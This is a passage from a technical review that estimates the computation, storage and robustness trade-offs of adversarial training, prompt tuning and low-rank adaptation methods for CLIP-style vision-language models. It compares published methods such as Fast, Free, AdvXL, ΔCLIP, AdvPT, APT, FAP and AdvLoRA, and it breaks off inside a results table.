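Other recent work has changed the training data. AdvFLYP uses one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection, and trains the encoder to match each altered image with its own caption, as in CLIP's pretraining. Xing and colleagues chose one million pairs to stay close to ImageNet's size and to limit training time, although they found that accuracy kept rising as they added pairs. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a new method with seven earlier ones, including TeCoA, FARE, AGFT and AdvFLYP, after fine-tuning on CC3M, a set of about three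 million captioned images. The paper also covers encoders larger than ViT-B/32, up to ViT-L/14.

### Free and Fast adversarial training

Researchers had found ways to make adversarial training cheaper before anyone applied it to CLIP, while still training every weight. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses every backward pass to change the weights as well as the image:

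1. The program takes a batch of images and adds the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. One forward and one backward pass produce gradients for the pixels and for the weights.
3. The program moves the perturbation by a full step of size ε, clips it to the limit and updates the weights.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the same batch N times, then moves to the next batch.

Each repetition takes 3F of compute, the same as an ordinary training step. To keep the total compute the same, the program divides the number of epochs by N. Training a robust classifier with this method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and about two days on ImageNet.

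Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a single attack step can be enough for training if it starts from a random point within the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the oldest attack of this kind and the one that needs the least compute, takes one step of size ε from the clean image. Researchers had dismissed it as too weak for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter added the random start and used a step of 1.25ε. They count an epoch of this training as two ordinary epochs, while counting passes gives 5F against 3F, or about 1.7 ordinary epochs.

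They also borrowed general techniques for quick training from a competition called DAWNBench, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With these techniques applied to all three methods, the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step, random start) | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
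| Free (8 repetitions) | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The original PGD-7 training took 4,966 minutes on a different network. Most of the speedup, a factor of 72, therefore came from changing the network and using the general techniques, with the same number of attack steps. Replacing PGD-7 with one step then cut the time by a further factor of 5.7. It also lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points, although Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training. On ImageNet, their method reached 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for Free training.

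### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to zero while the model still appears to resist the single-step attack it trains on. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. When they started the attack from the clean image instead of a random point, the final model had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. A random start with a larger step of 2ε also gave 0.00% under PGD. Stopping training before the collapse left models with about 40% robust accuracy, but only 71% clean accuracy.

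This happens because FGSM computes the slope of the loss at one point and takes a single step to the limit, assuming that the loss keeps rising in that direction. Training can then meet its objective by curving the loss surface so that this step produces a harmless perturbation. A multi-step attack recomputes the slope at each step and finds the harmful perturbations that remain.

Wong and colleagues' random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the straight-line assumption is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a larger ε, training collapses anyway. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead argues that the random start lets a model recover after each collapse. Experiments support this explanation,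 since training without a random start also survived when it switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse, while the standard Fast method failed for good after about 15,000 batches. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several later methods that try to prevent the collapse altogether. GradAlign trains the network to have similar gradients at the clean and altered images, which takes extra backward passes. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and skips the step that clips them to the limit. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs, so it needs storage but little extra computation.

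These methods would save little compute in the most common CLIP recipe. Replacing PGD-2 with one step reduces the compute from 7F to 5F, or 29%. Replacing FARE's PGD-10 would save much more, reducing it from 24F to 6F. CLIP fine-tuning is also short and often uses a small ε, and on CIFAR-10 the collapse is least likely under those conditions. It is not known whether the same holds for a pretrained transformer on ImageNet, and the recipes with known step counts in the table above all use at least two steps.

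### Low-resolution training in AdvXL

AdvXL shrinks the images to reduce the computation in every pass, including those in the attack. A 112-pixel image has a quarter as many squares as a 224-pixel one, so a pass takes roughly a quarter of the computation. Training begins with a long stage on small images under a weak attack and ends with a short stage on full-size images under PGD-3.

Wang and colleagues tested each part of this recipe on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three-quarters of the squares at random cut computation by the same amount but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%, presumably because it discards more information. Robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step (PGD-1) or three (PGD-3).

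The second stage was essential, because without it the model trained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3%. That figure is also evidence that the first stage, 200 epochs of single-step training at 4/255, didn't cause catastrophic overfitting.

The savings allowed Wang and colleagues to train much larger models. Their largest, with one billion parameters, was trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. It reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from a previous record of 59.6%, with about 12 times the computation. They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation as their method. The pass count gives a factor of 19 if full resolution means 336 pixels, and about 8 if it means 224.

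Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since studied larger models and synthetic training images on ImageNet. They ran into different problems, an oscillating loss and overfitting. The most direct successor to AdvXL is ΔCLIP, which uses the same kind of schedule to train a model that can match images to any text.

### ΔCLIP: adversarial training from the start

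Wang and colleagues argue that TeCoA and FARE lose so much clean accuracy because they overfit to ImageNet, which is small and narrow compared with CLIP's pretraining data. They therefore train ΔCLIP on adversarial images throughout its pretraining. At each step, the attack alters a batch of images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them with the right ones.

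Wang and colleagues first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it. They drew images from DataComp-1B and mixed the original web captions equally with synthetic ones. They added a second loss that trains the model to write captions, because early experiments suggested it improved both clean and robust accuracy. Training had three stages, with ε at 4/255 in the first two and 8/255 in the last.

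The next table compares the result with TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. The ImageNet columns come directly from *Double Visual Defense*, and the remaining two columns are averages calculated from its results on nine other datasets.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
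| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14 (336 pixels) | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

The ImageNet figures for TeCoA and FARE differ by about two points from those of Schlarmann and colleagues because the robustness tests used a different random sample of 1,000 images. Chance could shift a result by a point or two, but ΔCLIP leads by far more. On the nine other datasets, ΔCLIP matches the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP and has more than twice the robust accuracy of either fine-tuned model.

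The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, ΔCLIP keeps 88.0% accuracy under attack, against 12.7% for FARE and 8.5% for TeCoA. On EuroSAT's satellite photographs, it keeps only 5.0%, less than FARE's 11.1% and TeCoA's 6.5%, and its clean accuracy is 37.8%, against 61.4% for CLIP. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is 46.1%, nearly twice FARE's 23.7% but far below CLIP's 77.5%.

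ΔCLIP's lead could have causes other than longer adversarial training. Its image encoder has 632 million parameters, against 304 million for the other two, and it takes images at 336 pixels instead of 224. Its training data and captions are also different. The car results show how much the data can matter. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M without adversarial training, has 89.6% clean accuracy on cars, against 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size. The comparison can't show how much of ΔCLIP's gain came from adversarial pretraining because it lacks two controls: an undefended ViT-H/14 trained on ΔCLIP's data, and the same model after a short FARE run.

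The "double" in the title refers to a second round of adversarial training, this time for LLaVA. Wang and colleagues built a LLaVA on ΔCLIP and trained it on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. On VQAv2, a test of questions about images, the score under attack at 8/255 was 20.7 with a FARE encoder and 41.1 with ΔCLIP alone. The second round raised it to 52.4 but lowered the clean score from 74.8 to 69.5. It used PGD-5 and LoRA and took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. It also depended on the compute-intensive first round, since the same training collapsed when it started from standard CLIP.

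### How much did the attack add?

Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times more computation than ordinary training, which is consistent with strong attacks. By the pass count, training with PGD-10 takes 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts the factor at 9. But ΔCLIP used two to four attack steps, for which the pass count gives factors of only 2.3 to 3.7. These would rise to between 3 and 5 if the code needlessly computed weight gradients at every attack step.

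The same method gives a total for the whole schedule. In this estimate, F is the compute for one pass of a 224-pixel image, and the compute for a pass is proportional to the number of squares in the image, which is 64 at 112 pixels, 256 at 224 and 576 at 336.

| Stage | Samples | Image size | Cost of one pass | Passes with attack | Total with attack | Total without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
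| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 | 0.25F | 7 (PGD-2) | 8.96 billion F | 3.84 billion F |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 | 1F | 9 (PGD-3) | 4.61 billion F | 1.54 billion F |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 | 2.25F | 11 (PGD-4) | 3.17 billion F | 0.86 billion F |
| All | 5.76 billion | | | | 16.7 billion F | 6.2 billion F |

"Passes" means the equivalent number of forward passes. The attack multiplied the image encoder's computation by 2.7. Ordinary training on the same 5.76 billion samples at 224 pixels throughout would take 17.3 billion F, so the small images in the first stage saved enough computation to offset the entire attack. But an engineer could also train a clean model on small images, so adversarial training still adds computation.

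One pass of ViT-H/14 at 224 pixels takes about 162 billion multiply-adds, which puts ΔCLIP's total at 2.7 × 10²¹. That is about 90% of what CLIP's pretraining used for the ViT-L/14 image encoder, and more than 500 times as much as a FARE run. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* reports over 10²¹ operations for a record-setting classifier on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. ΔCLIP took about five times as many by the same measure, which counts each multiply-add as two operations.

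The sum leaves out some of the computation. The largest omission may be training the text encoder, which Wang and colleagues did beforehand on the same schedule with clean data. If that required a complete clean run with its own image encoder, it added at least another 6.2 billion F, and the combined total would be 3.7 times that of a clean run. The captioning loss also needs a text decoder, which runs at every update and possibly at every attack step, and another model had to write the synthetic captions. The sum also omits the computation for comparing every square with every other, which grows faster than the number of squares.

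The training time suggests that these omissions were substantial or that the hardware was idle much of the time. A TPU v4-512 pod has 256 chips, so a week comes to about 43,000 chip-hours. If the chips had done only the image encoder's computation, they would have run at about an eighth of their theoretical speed, well below the 30% to 75% that Epoch AI found for common architectures on GPUs.

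## How do prompt-only defences work, and what do they save?

Prompt-only defences always save storage, because the encoders stay unchanged and each new task adds only a small file. They save much computation only if they generate one attack per image and reuse it, and defences that do this have lost most of the robustness that prompt training can add. Defences that generate new attacks throughout training use about as much computation per image as full adversarial fine-tuning, or several times more when there are many classes. They train quickly mainly because they use few images.

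The estimates below use the pass counts from the earlier section. They assume that the code processes all 77 positions of every class sentence and that the encoder is ViT-B/32 unless otherwise stated.

### AdvPT attacks each image once

Zhang and colleagues built AdvPT on the code of CoOp. As described earlier, it attacks every training image once, without using the class sentences, and then trains the prompt on the stored embeddings. The attack is PGD-10 with ε = 8/255. For each batch of stored embeddings, the program takes three steps:

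1. It puts 32 trainable vectors in front of each class name and runs these sentences through the text encoder.
2. It compares the resulting class embeddings with the batch and computes the usual classification loss.
3. It sends gradients back through the frozen text encoder and updates the 32 vectors.

Training the prompt leaves the image encoder as vulnerable as before. An attacked photograph of a dog still gets the same wrong embedding, but the embedding of the "dog" sentence is now closer to it. This helps only if new attacks shift images in the same directions as the attacks used in training.

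The main test favoured the defence in that respect. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the weights of both encoders but does not know that anyone has tuned the prompt. Their PGD-40 test attack, like the training attack, ignores text. Under this attack at ε = 16/255, ViT-B/16 averaged 37.0% accuracy over eight datasets with the tuned prompt and 13.6% with a hand-written one (both averages calculated from the individual results). Under AutoAttack, which targets the match between image and text, accuracy with the tuned prompt was at most 29.5% on any dataset, while undefended CLIP scored zero.

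Extra training data does not explain AdvPT's gain under PGD. A linear classifier trained on clean image embeddings stayed below 14% accuracy on all seven datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it. But randomly rescaling the image, which needs no training, averaged 58.8% under the same attack, far above AdvPT's 37.0%. This suggests that the attack was too weak to rank defences reliably.

With ViT-B/16, AdvPT's 32 vectors contain 16,384 tunable parameters. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 vectors on Oxford Pets and concluded that the number of parameters did not limit the method.

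### The "100×" efficiency claim

Zhang and colleagues timed AdvPT against PGD-10 adversarial training on Oxford Pets, using the same batch size and including the time spent building the store of embeddings. They report that AdvPT took at most a tenth of the time and was at least ten times more effective, and they put its efficiency advantage at more than 100×.

The last figure appears to be the product of the other two. If so, it does not measure the saving in time or computation. A method that runs in a tenth of the time and improves accuracy ten times as much would have a product of 100, but it is only ten times faster. The tenfold speedup is the relevant figure for a GPU budget.

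Counting passes gives a separate estimate of the saving. The estimate uses ViT-B/16, 37 classes and a batch size of 32, and assumes every method runs for 100 epochs.

| Training method | Estimated computation per training image |
|---|---|
| PGD-10 adversarial training of the image encoder | 2,300F |
| AdvPT, repeating the attack in every epoch | 2,240F |
| AdvPT, repeating the attack but storing the original embeddings | 2,140F |
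| Fast adversarial training (one step, random start) | 500F |
| AdvPT as published | 61F |

AdvPT needs about one thirty-eighth of the computation of PGD-10 adversarial training. Nearly all of that saving comes from caching. Without caching, training 16,384 parameters instead of 86 million saves 3% of the computation, or 7% if the program stores only the original embeddings that the attack uses for comparison.

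The estimate also fits the finding that Fast adversarial training was much quicker than PGD-10 but still well behind AdvPT.

The estimated saving depends heavily on the assumption that both methods train for the same number of epochs. AdvPT's whole run uses as much computation as 2.7 epochs of PGD-10 adversarial training, or 12 epochs of the Fast version. A pretrained encoder may not need 100 epochs of full fine-tuning. FARE used two, although each covered all of ImageNet and so gave the encoder far more updates than an epoch on Pets would. On ImageNet, where AdvPT trains for five epochs, its estimated advantage over five epochs of PGD-10 adversarial training is a factor of about 4.5, down from 38.

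### APT attacks the current prompt

The design of APT follows from an experiment on how prompts affect attacks. Li and colleagues used each of six fixed prompts both to classify images and to build attacks. For five of the six classifier prompts, the most damaging attack used the same prompt as the classifier, and for the sixth, the same-prompt attack was within 0.06 percentage points of the most damaging one. Attacking with a different prompt left accuracy up to 3.26 points higher. Robust accuracy also varied with the classifier's prompt, from 8.5% for a string of random letters to 10.6% for "this is a photo of a".

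APT builds a new attack against the latest prompt at every update, because an attack built for an older prompt is weaker. Each attack starts from a random perturbation and takes three steps of size 2ε/3.

A prompt with one shared vector has 512 tunable parameters, and one with 16 shared vectors has 8,192. Li and colleagues also trained a version with separate vectors for each class. With 16 vectors per class, it has 81,920 parameters on EuroSAT's ten classes and 8,192,000 on ImageNet's thousand, which is about 9% of the number in the image encoder.

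On ImageNet, the largest of these prompts has 16,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, but they all need about the same computation. Each version runs one sentence per class through the same text encoder, and the attack on the image is identical.

The title of *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* refers to the single shared vector. With 16 training images per class and ε = 4/255, Li and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 16.75% with one shared vector and 20.19% with sixteen. Using one vector instead of sixteen therefore lowers robust accuracy by 3.4 points and saves 15 kilobytes of storage and almost no computation. One vector per class did as well as sixteen per class (20.77% and 20.68%), but class-specific vectors work only for the classes they were trained on.

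### How much robustness does caching give up?

Li and colleagues measured how much worse APT performs in its cacheable version, which always attacks the same fixed sentence. These are averages over 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class and ε = 4/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Shared prompt, fixed attack | 44.4% | 12.3% |
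| Shared prompt, fresh attacks | 51.1% | 20.2% |
| Class-specific prompt, fixed attack | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| Class-specific prompt, fresh attacks | 54.2% | 20.7% |

For the shared prompt, training on a fixed set of altered images gives only a fifth of the robustness gain from fresh attacks, but over 60% of the gain in clean accuracy. For the class-specific prompt, it gives less than a tenth of the robustness gain. Training on fixed images mostly teaches the prompt to recognise the dataset's classes, so an attacker who targets the finished prompt can find perturbations that never appeared in training.

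A direct comparison of AdvPT and APT supports the same conclusion. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, adapted AdvPT to APT's settings and tested both on the same adversarially trained encoder, against an attacker who knows the prompt. With 16 images per class, AdvPT reached 13.13% robust accuracy and APT 20.26%, compared with 10.40% for hand-written prompts. With all the training data, AdvPT reached 15.30% and APT 23.69%. AdvPT had slightly higher clean accuracy in both cases.

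Caching is a poor trade on ImageNet, where it would save APT only about 14% of its computation.

A program could also refresh the stored embeddings periodically, for example with a new attack every ten epochs. On EuroSAT, this would take about 220F per training image, compared with 90F for a single attack and 1,480F for fresh attacks throughout. Li and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so it is unclear how much robustness this schedule would keep.

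### Visual prompts

As a baseline, Li and colleagues used a visual prompt, a single pattern of roughly 8,000 trainable pixel values added to every image. It takes 10F per image, far less computation than APT takes on ImageNet, but it raised average robust accuracy by only one point over hand-written prompts in the 16-image setting.

Larger visual prompts can take much more computation. Mao and colleagues, who introduced TeCoA, also trained a visual prompt with 200 extra tokens and a trainable border 40 pixels wide. The tokens contain 200 × 768 = 153,600 parameters and the border 88,320, for a total of 0.24 million, or 0.3% as many as the image encoder has.

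ViT-B/32 normally processes 50 tokens per image, so adding 200 makes every pass take about five times as much computation. With PGD-2, training such a prompt takes an estimated 30F per image, compared with 7F for adversarial training of the whole encoder. The extra tokens stay in place after training, so classifying an image also takes about five times as much computation.

### FAP saves by using fewer images

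Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, set out to train prompts on very little data. Their method, FAP, inserts two trainable tokens into each of the first nine layers of both the image encoder and the text encoder. A trainable projection computes the text tokens from the image tokens.

FAP has 0.42 million tunable parameters, most of them probably in the projection. A single matrix that converts 768 numbers to 512 has 393,216 entries, while the image tokens contain 13,824 numbers.

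The loss combines the ordinary classification loss on clean images with a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions for an image before and after the attack. The penalty gives more weight to that difference when the embeddings of the clean and adversarial images are similar. Zhou and colleagues added the clean-image part because some runs on small samples failed without it, with the loss levelling off soon after training began.

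With PGD-2, including the clean image raises the estimated image-side computation from 6F to 8F per image, more than the 7F of full adversarial fine-tuning. But robust accuracy on the training classes rose from 30.10% with a purely adversarial loss to 39.15% with the full FAP loss.

Zhou and colleagues also published one of the few timing comparisons for these methods. They trained on ImageNet with one A40 graphics card and measured average accuracy on other datasets at ε = 1/255.

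| Method | Images per class | Tunable parameters | Days | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompt | 16 | 0.07 million | 0.65 | 41.96% | 12.97% |
| Visual prompt | all | 0.24 million | 49.9 | 46.58% | 25.21% |
| FAP | 16 | 0.42 million | 0.71 | 48.18% | 25.06% |
| FAP | 32 | 0.43 million | 1.43 | 49.93% | 25.39% |

The FAP paper concludes that FAP speeds up training by more than 97%, which is correct when FAP is compared with visual prompting on all of ImageNet. But FAP saw only 1.25% of the images. Visual prompting took 49.9 days on the full set, so 1.25% of the images would take it about 0.62 days. On an equal number of images, FAP is slightly slower than visual prompting, as the two 16-image rows also show.

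FAP's main advantage is that it learns more from each image. Trained on 16 images per class, it was nearly as robust as a visual prompt trained on the full dataset. A visual prompt trained on the same small sample was about half as robust.

The 49.9-day baseline also makes adversarial training look slower than it needs to be. By the earlier estimate, ten epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, with PGD-3 and an encoder of the same size, would take under four A100 GPU-hours of computation. Loading the images would add time, and an A40 is slower than an A100, but neither comes close to explaining 50 days.

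The FAP run looks slow too. Zhou and colleagues trained for five epochs in this kind of test, so 16,000 images make 80,000 presentations. Finishing these in 0.71 days works out to about 1.3 images per second. At that rate, the image encoder's arithmetic would use less than 1% of an A40's capacity.

The text encoder may account for much of the remaining time. In a batch of four, for example, one forward pass over ImageNet's thousand class sentences takes 165F per image, about twenty times as much as all of FAP's image-side computation. If that is the cause, larger batches or stored text embeddings would speed up the visual-prompt runs far more than a smaller prompt would. Larger batches could also speed up FAP, but it would still have to recompute its text embeddings at every update.

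### AMPT trains several prompts

Newer methods try to increase robustness by training more than one text prompt. Adversarial mixture prompt tuning (AMPT, also known as MoAPT), by Zhao and colleagues, trains eight prompts of 16 vectors each. A small network called a router computes a weight for each prompt from the image embedding, and the classifier uses the weighted average of the prompts' class embeddings.

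The eight shared prompts contain 65,536 parameters, not counting the router's two layers. They multiply the text encoder's work by eight, because each prompt needs its own sentence for every class. On Oxford Pets, the estimated computation rises from APT's 8.5F to 19F per image, assuming the same batch size of 32.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AMPT takes more computation to train. Because of limited computing resources, they used three prompts instead of eight for ImageNet, SUN397 and Stanford Cars, the three datasets with the most classes. Three prompts add only about 16,000 parameters to APT's 8,192, so the limit cannot have been room to store the parameters.

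AMPT's robust accuracy was 20.94% with 16 images per class and 25.85% with all the training data, which was 0.7 and 2.2 points higher than APT's. A few prompts may be enough to get most of the benefit. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose from 56.75% with one prompt to 59.55% with three and 60.12% with eight.

The evidence for using several prompts comes from another experiment, which kept the total number of parameters equal. Averaged over five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors were 4.34 points more robust than one prompt of 64. But the four prompts require four times as much computation in the text encoder, because a sentence occupies 77 positions whether its prompt has 16 vectors or 64. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether several short prompts would also be more robust than one long prompt for the same amount of computation.

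### ADAPT adds decoys

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, trained prompts on half of each dataset's classes and tested them on both halves. On Caltech101, as training went on, APT's loss under attack stayed stable for the classes used in training but kept rising for the others. Extra epochs can therefore do harm as well as use computation.

Their explanation is that the prompt learns shortcuts, meaning patterns that defeat the attack on familiar classes and are useless on new ones. Their method, ADAPT, trains one target prompt and two decoy prompts. At each update:

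1. The program attacks the batch of images using the target prompt.
2. It picks one decoy at random and trains it to classify the altered images while moving away from the meaning of the hand-written prompt. This is supposed to make the decoy learn shortcuts.
3. It trains the target prompt to classify the same images, to stay close to the hand-written prompt and to keep its average embedding perpendicular to the decoy's.

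The three prompts have 24,576 parameters, of which only the target prompt's 8,192 remain after training. The decoy adds another forward and backward pass of the text encoder to every update, so ADAPT does twice as much text-encoder computation as APT during training. The decoy adds no computation when the model later classifies images.

At ε = 4/255, APT had an average robust accuracy of 10.96% on new classes, compared with 16.14% for a hand-written prompt on the same encoder, so training the prompt had reduced robustness on these classes. ADAPT recovered most of the loss, with 15.65%, and matched APT on the classes used in training.

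Part of this improvement does not depend on the decoys. When Chen and colleagues removed the term that keeps the target perpendicular to the decoy, the decoys could no longer influence the target, but robust accuracy on new classes was still 13.16%. Nearly half of the gain over APT therefore seems to come from keeping the target close to the hand-written prompt, which requires only stored embeddings and no extra pass through the text encoder.

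### Parameters and computation side by side

The next table compares these methods, all with three attack steps and a batch size of 32, although the published FAP runs used two steps. The table omits AdvPT because its compute per image depends on how many epochs reuse the stored embeddings.

| Method | Parameters, Pets (37 classes) | Parameters, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Computation per image, Pets | Computation per image, ImageNet |
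|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 87 million | 87 million | 9F | 9F |
| Visual prompt (pixels) | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | 10F | 10F |
| APT, one shared vector | 512 | 512 | 8.5F | 48F |
| APT, 16 shared vectors | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8.5F | 48F |
| APT, 16 vectors per class | 303,104 | 8.2 million | 8.5F | 48F |
| FAP | 0.42 million | 0.42 million | 12F | 52F |
| ADAPT | 24,576 | 24,576 | 10F | 90F |
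| AMPT | 65,536 plus router | 24,576 plus router | 19F | 131F |

Only APT on Pets takes less computation than full adversarial fine-tuning, and it saves about 6%. On ImageNet, every method that trains a text prompt takes at least five times as much computation as full fine-tuning. Larger batches and shorter sentences would reduce the ImageNet figures considerably, as described earlier.

After training, an engineer can store the class embeddings and remove the text encoder, as with plain CLIP. The embeddings for ImageNet take up about one megabyte, even if the prompt had 8.2 million parameters. AMPT needs one set of embeddings per prompt, plus a little arithmetic to combine them. One copy of the image encoder can then serve any number of tasks.

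### Converting epochs into image presentations

Prompt-tuning papers often report many epochs on very few images, so the next table converts epochs into image presentations. The last column multiplies these by the estimated computation per image.

| Training run | Images | Epochs | Presentations | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT, EuroSAT, 16 per class | 160 | 200 | 32,000 | 0.24 million F |
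| APT, Pets, 16 per class | 592 | 200 | 118,400 | 1.0 million F |
| APT, ImageNet, 16 per class | 16,000 | 50 | 800,000 | 39 million F |
| APT, ImageNet, 100 per class | 100,000 | 20 | 2 million | 96 million F |
| TeCoA, all of ImageNet | 1.28 million | 10 | 12.8 million | 90 million F |

Two hundred epochs on EuroSAT amount to 32,000 image presentations, or 2.5% of one ImageNet epoch. Full adversarial fine-tuning for the same number of presentations would take 0.29 million F, about half a minute of arithmetic on an A100 at 30% of its peak speed. APT saves about a sixth of that, which is too little at this scale to be a reason for choosing one method over the other.

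APT's 100-image ImageNet run makes two million image presentations, equal to about one and a half passes through the full dataset. TeCoA made more than six times as many, but the text encoder adds so much compute to each APT presentation that the two methods' total compute is about equal. Cutting the padding from the class sentences would reduce APT's total to roughly 40 million F, a little under half of TeCoA's.

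Li and colleagues stopped at 100 images per class because they lacked the computing resources to train on all of ImageNet. Twenty epochs on the full dataset would have taken an estimated 1.2 billion F, nearly 14 times what TeCoA needed to train every weight of the same image encoder.

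## What do adapters and low-rank updates save?

Adapters and low-rank updates save a lot of storage and some memory, but usually little time. In published comparisons with full adversarial fine-tuning, LoRA and its adversarial variants have cut training time by 6% to 29%, and the larger savings probably come from how the researchers coded the attack. In ordinary training of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA has been slower than full fine-tuning.

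### Where the trainable part sits

An adapter placed after the image encoder receives the finished embedding, so updating it requires no backward pass through the encoder. Updating LoRA matrices requires a backward pass to the earliest layer that contains one. In both cases, computing the attack still requires a backward pass through the whole encoder to the pixels.

The pass count from earlier gives these estimates of computation per image:

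| Trainable part | No attack | 3 attack steps | 10 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter after the encoder | 1F | 7F | 21F |
| LoRA in the top half of the layers | 1.5F | 7.5F | 21.5F |
| LoRA in every layer | 2F | 8F | 22F |
| All weights | 3F | 9F | 23F |

Without an attack, the adapter takes half as much computation as LoRA in every layer. With ten attack steps, the difference is under 5%.

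*InstantFT* (2025) gives operation counts for small convolutional networks trained without attacks. Compared with full fine-tuning, training only the last layer reduced the operations in the backward pass by a factor of more than 850. Training only the bias terms updated even fewer parameters but reduced those operations by a factor of just 2.4 to 3.1, because gradients still had to be computed through every layer. LoRA in every layer required 40% to 52% of the full backward computation, close to the half expected from the pass count.

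The position of the added weights also affects how much compute it takes to run the model. If ten tasks each have their own adapter after the encoder, they can all share one pass through the encoder. LoRA changes the encoder's output, so ten tasks with separate LoRA updates need ten passes.

### Counting LoRA's parameters

In LoRA's formula, W + BA, the frozen matrix W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is the rank. This gives the number of tunable parameters:

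> r × (m + n)

A rank-32 update to one 768-by-768 attention matrix in ViT-B/16 has 32 × (768 + 768) = 49,152 parameters, or 8.3% as many as the matrix.

In a common arrangement, LoRA covers five matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers. Three are attention matrices (for queries, keys and values), and the other two are feed-forward matrices that connect 768 numbers to 3,072. At rank 32, the total is:

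> 12 × 32 × (3 × 1,536 + 2 × 3,840) = 4,718,592

These 4.72 million parameters are about 5.5% of the encoder's 86 million. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same count for a ViT-B with this arrangement. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 2 would need about 0.3 million.

### Four adversarial versions of LoRA

Yuan and colleagues worked with image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvLoRA for BLIP, an image-text model from Salesforce. Two methods for training CLIP on a few images per class followed in 2025. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) proposed AdvCLIP-LoRA, and *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) proposed a method that gradually strengthens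 the attack.

| Method | Model | Rank | Tunable share | Attack steps | Training length | Time relative to full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLoRA | BLIP | 10 | 1.3% | 3 | 5 epochs | 94% |
| FullLoRA | ViT-B | 32 | 5.7% | 10 | 40 epochs | 75% |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA | CLIP ViT-B | 2 | about 0.4% (estimate) | 1 to 10 | about 500 updates per training image per class | – |
| DAC-LoRA | CLIP ViT-B | – | – | varies | 500 updates | – |

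Dashes mark missing figures. The estimate for AdvCLIP-LoRA assumes that LoRA covers the six large matrices in every layer of both encoders.

### AdvLoRA

LoRA normally starts with random numbers in one thin matrix and zeros in the other, so their product BA is zero. AdvLoRA instead sorts the columns of the pretrained weight matrix W into ten clusters and builds the two matrices from the cluster centres and the columns' distances to them. It then adjusts the matrices so that their product resembles W. A trainable scale controls how much the product contributes.

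Ji and colleagues tested retrieval on MSCOCO and Flickr30K, two collections of captioned photographs. The model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Each score below is the percentage of searches that return a correct match in the first 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cutoffs and both directions. Every method used PGD-3 attacks at ε = 1/255 in both training and testing.

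| Method | Tunable parameters | Time | Memory | MSCOCO, attacked | Flickr30K, attacked |
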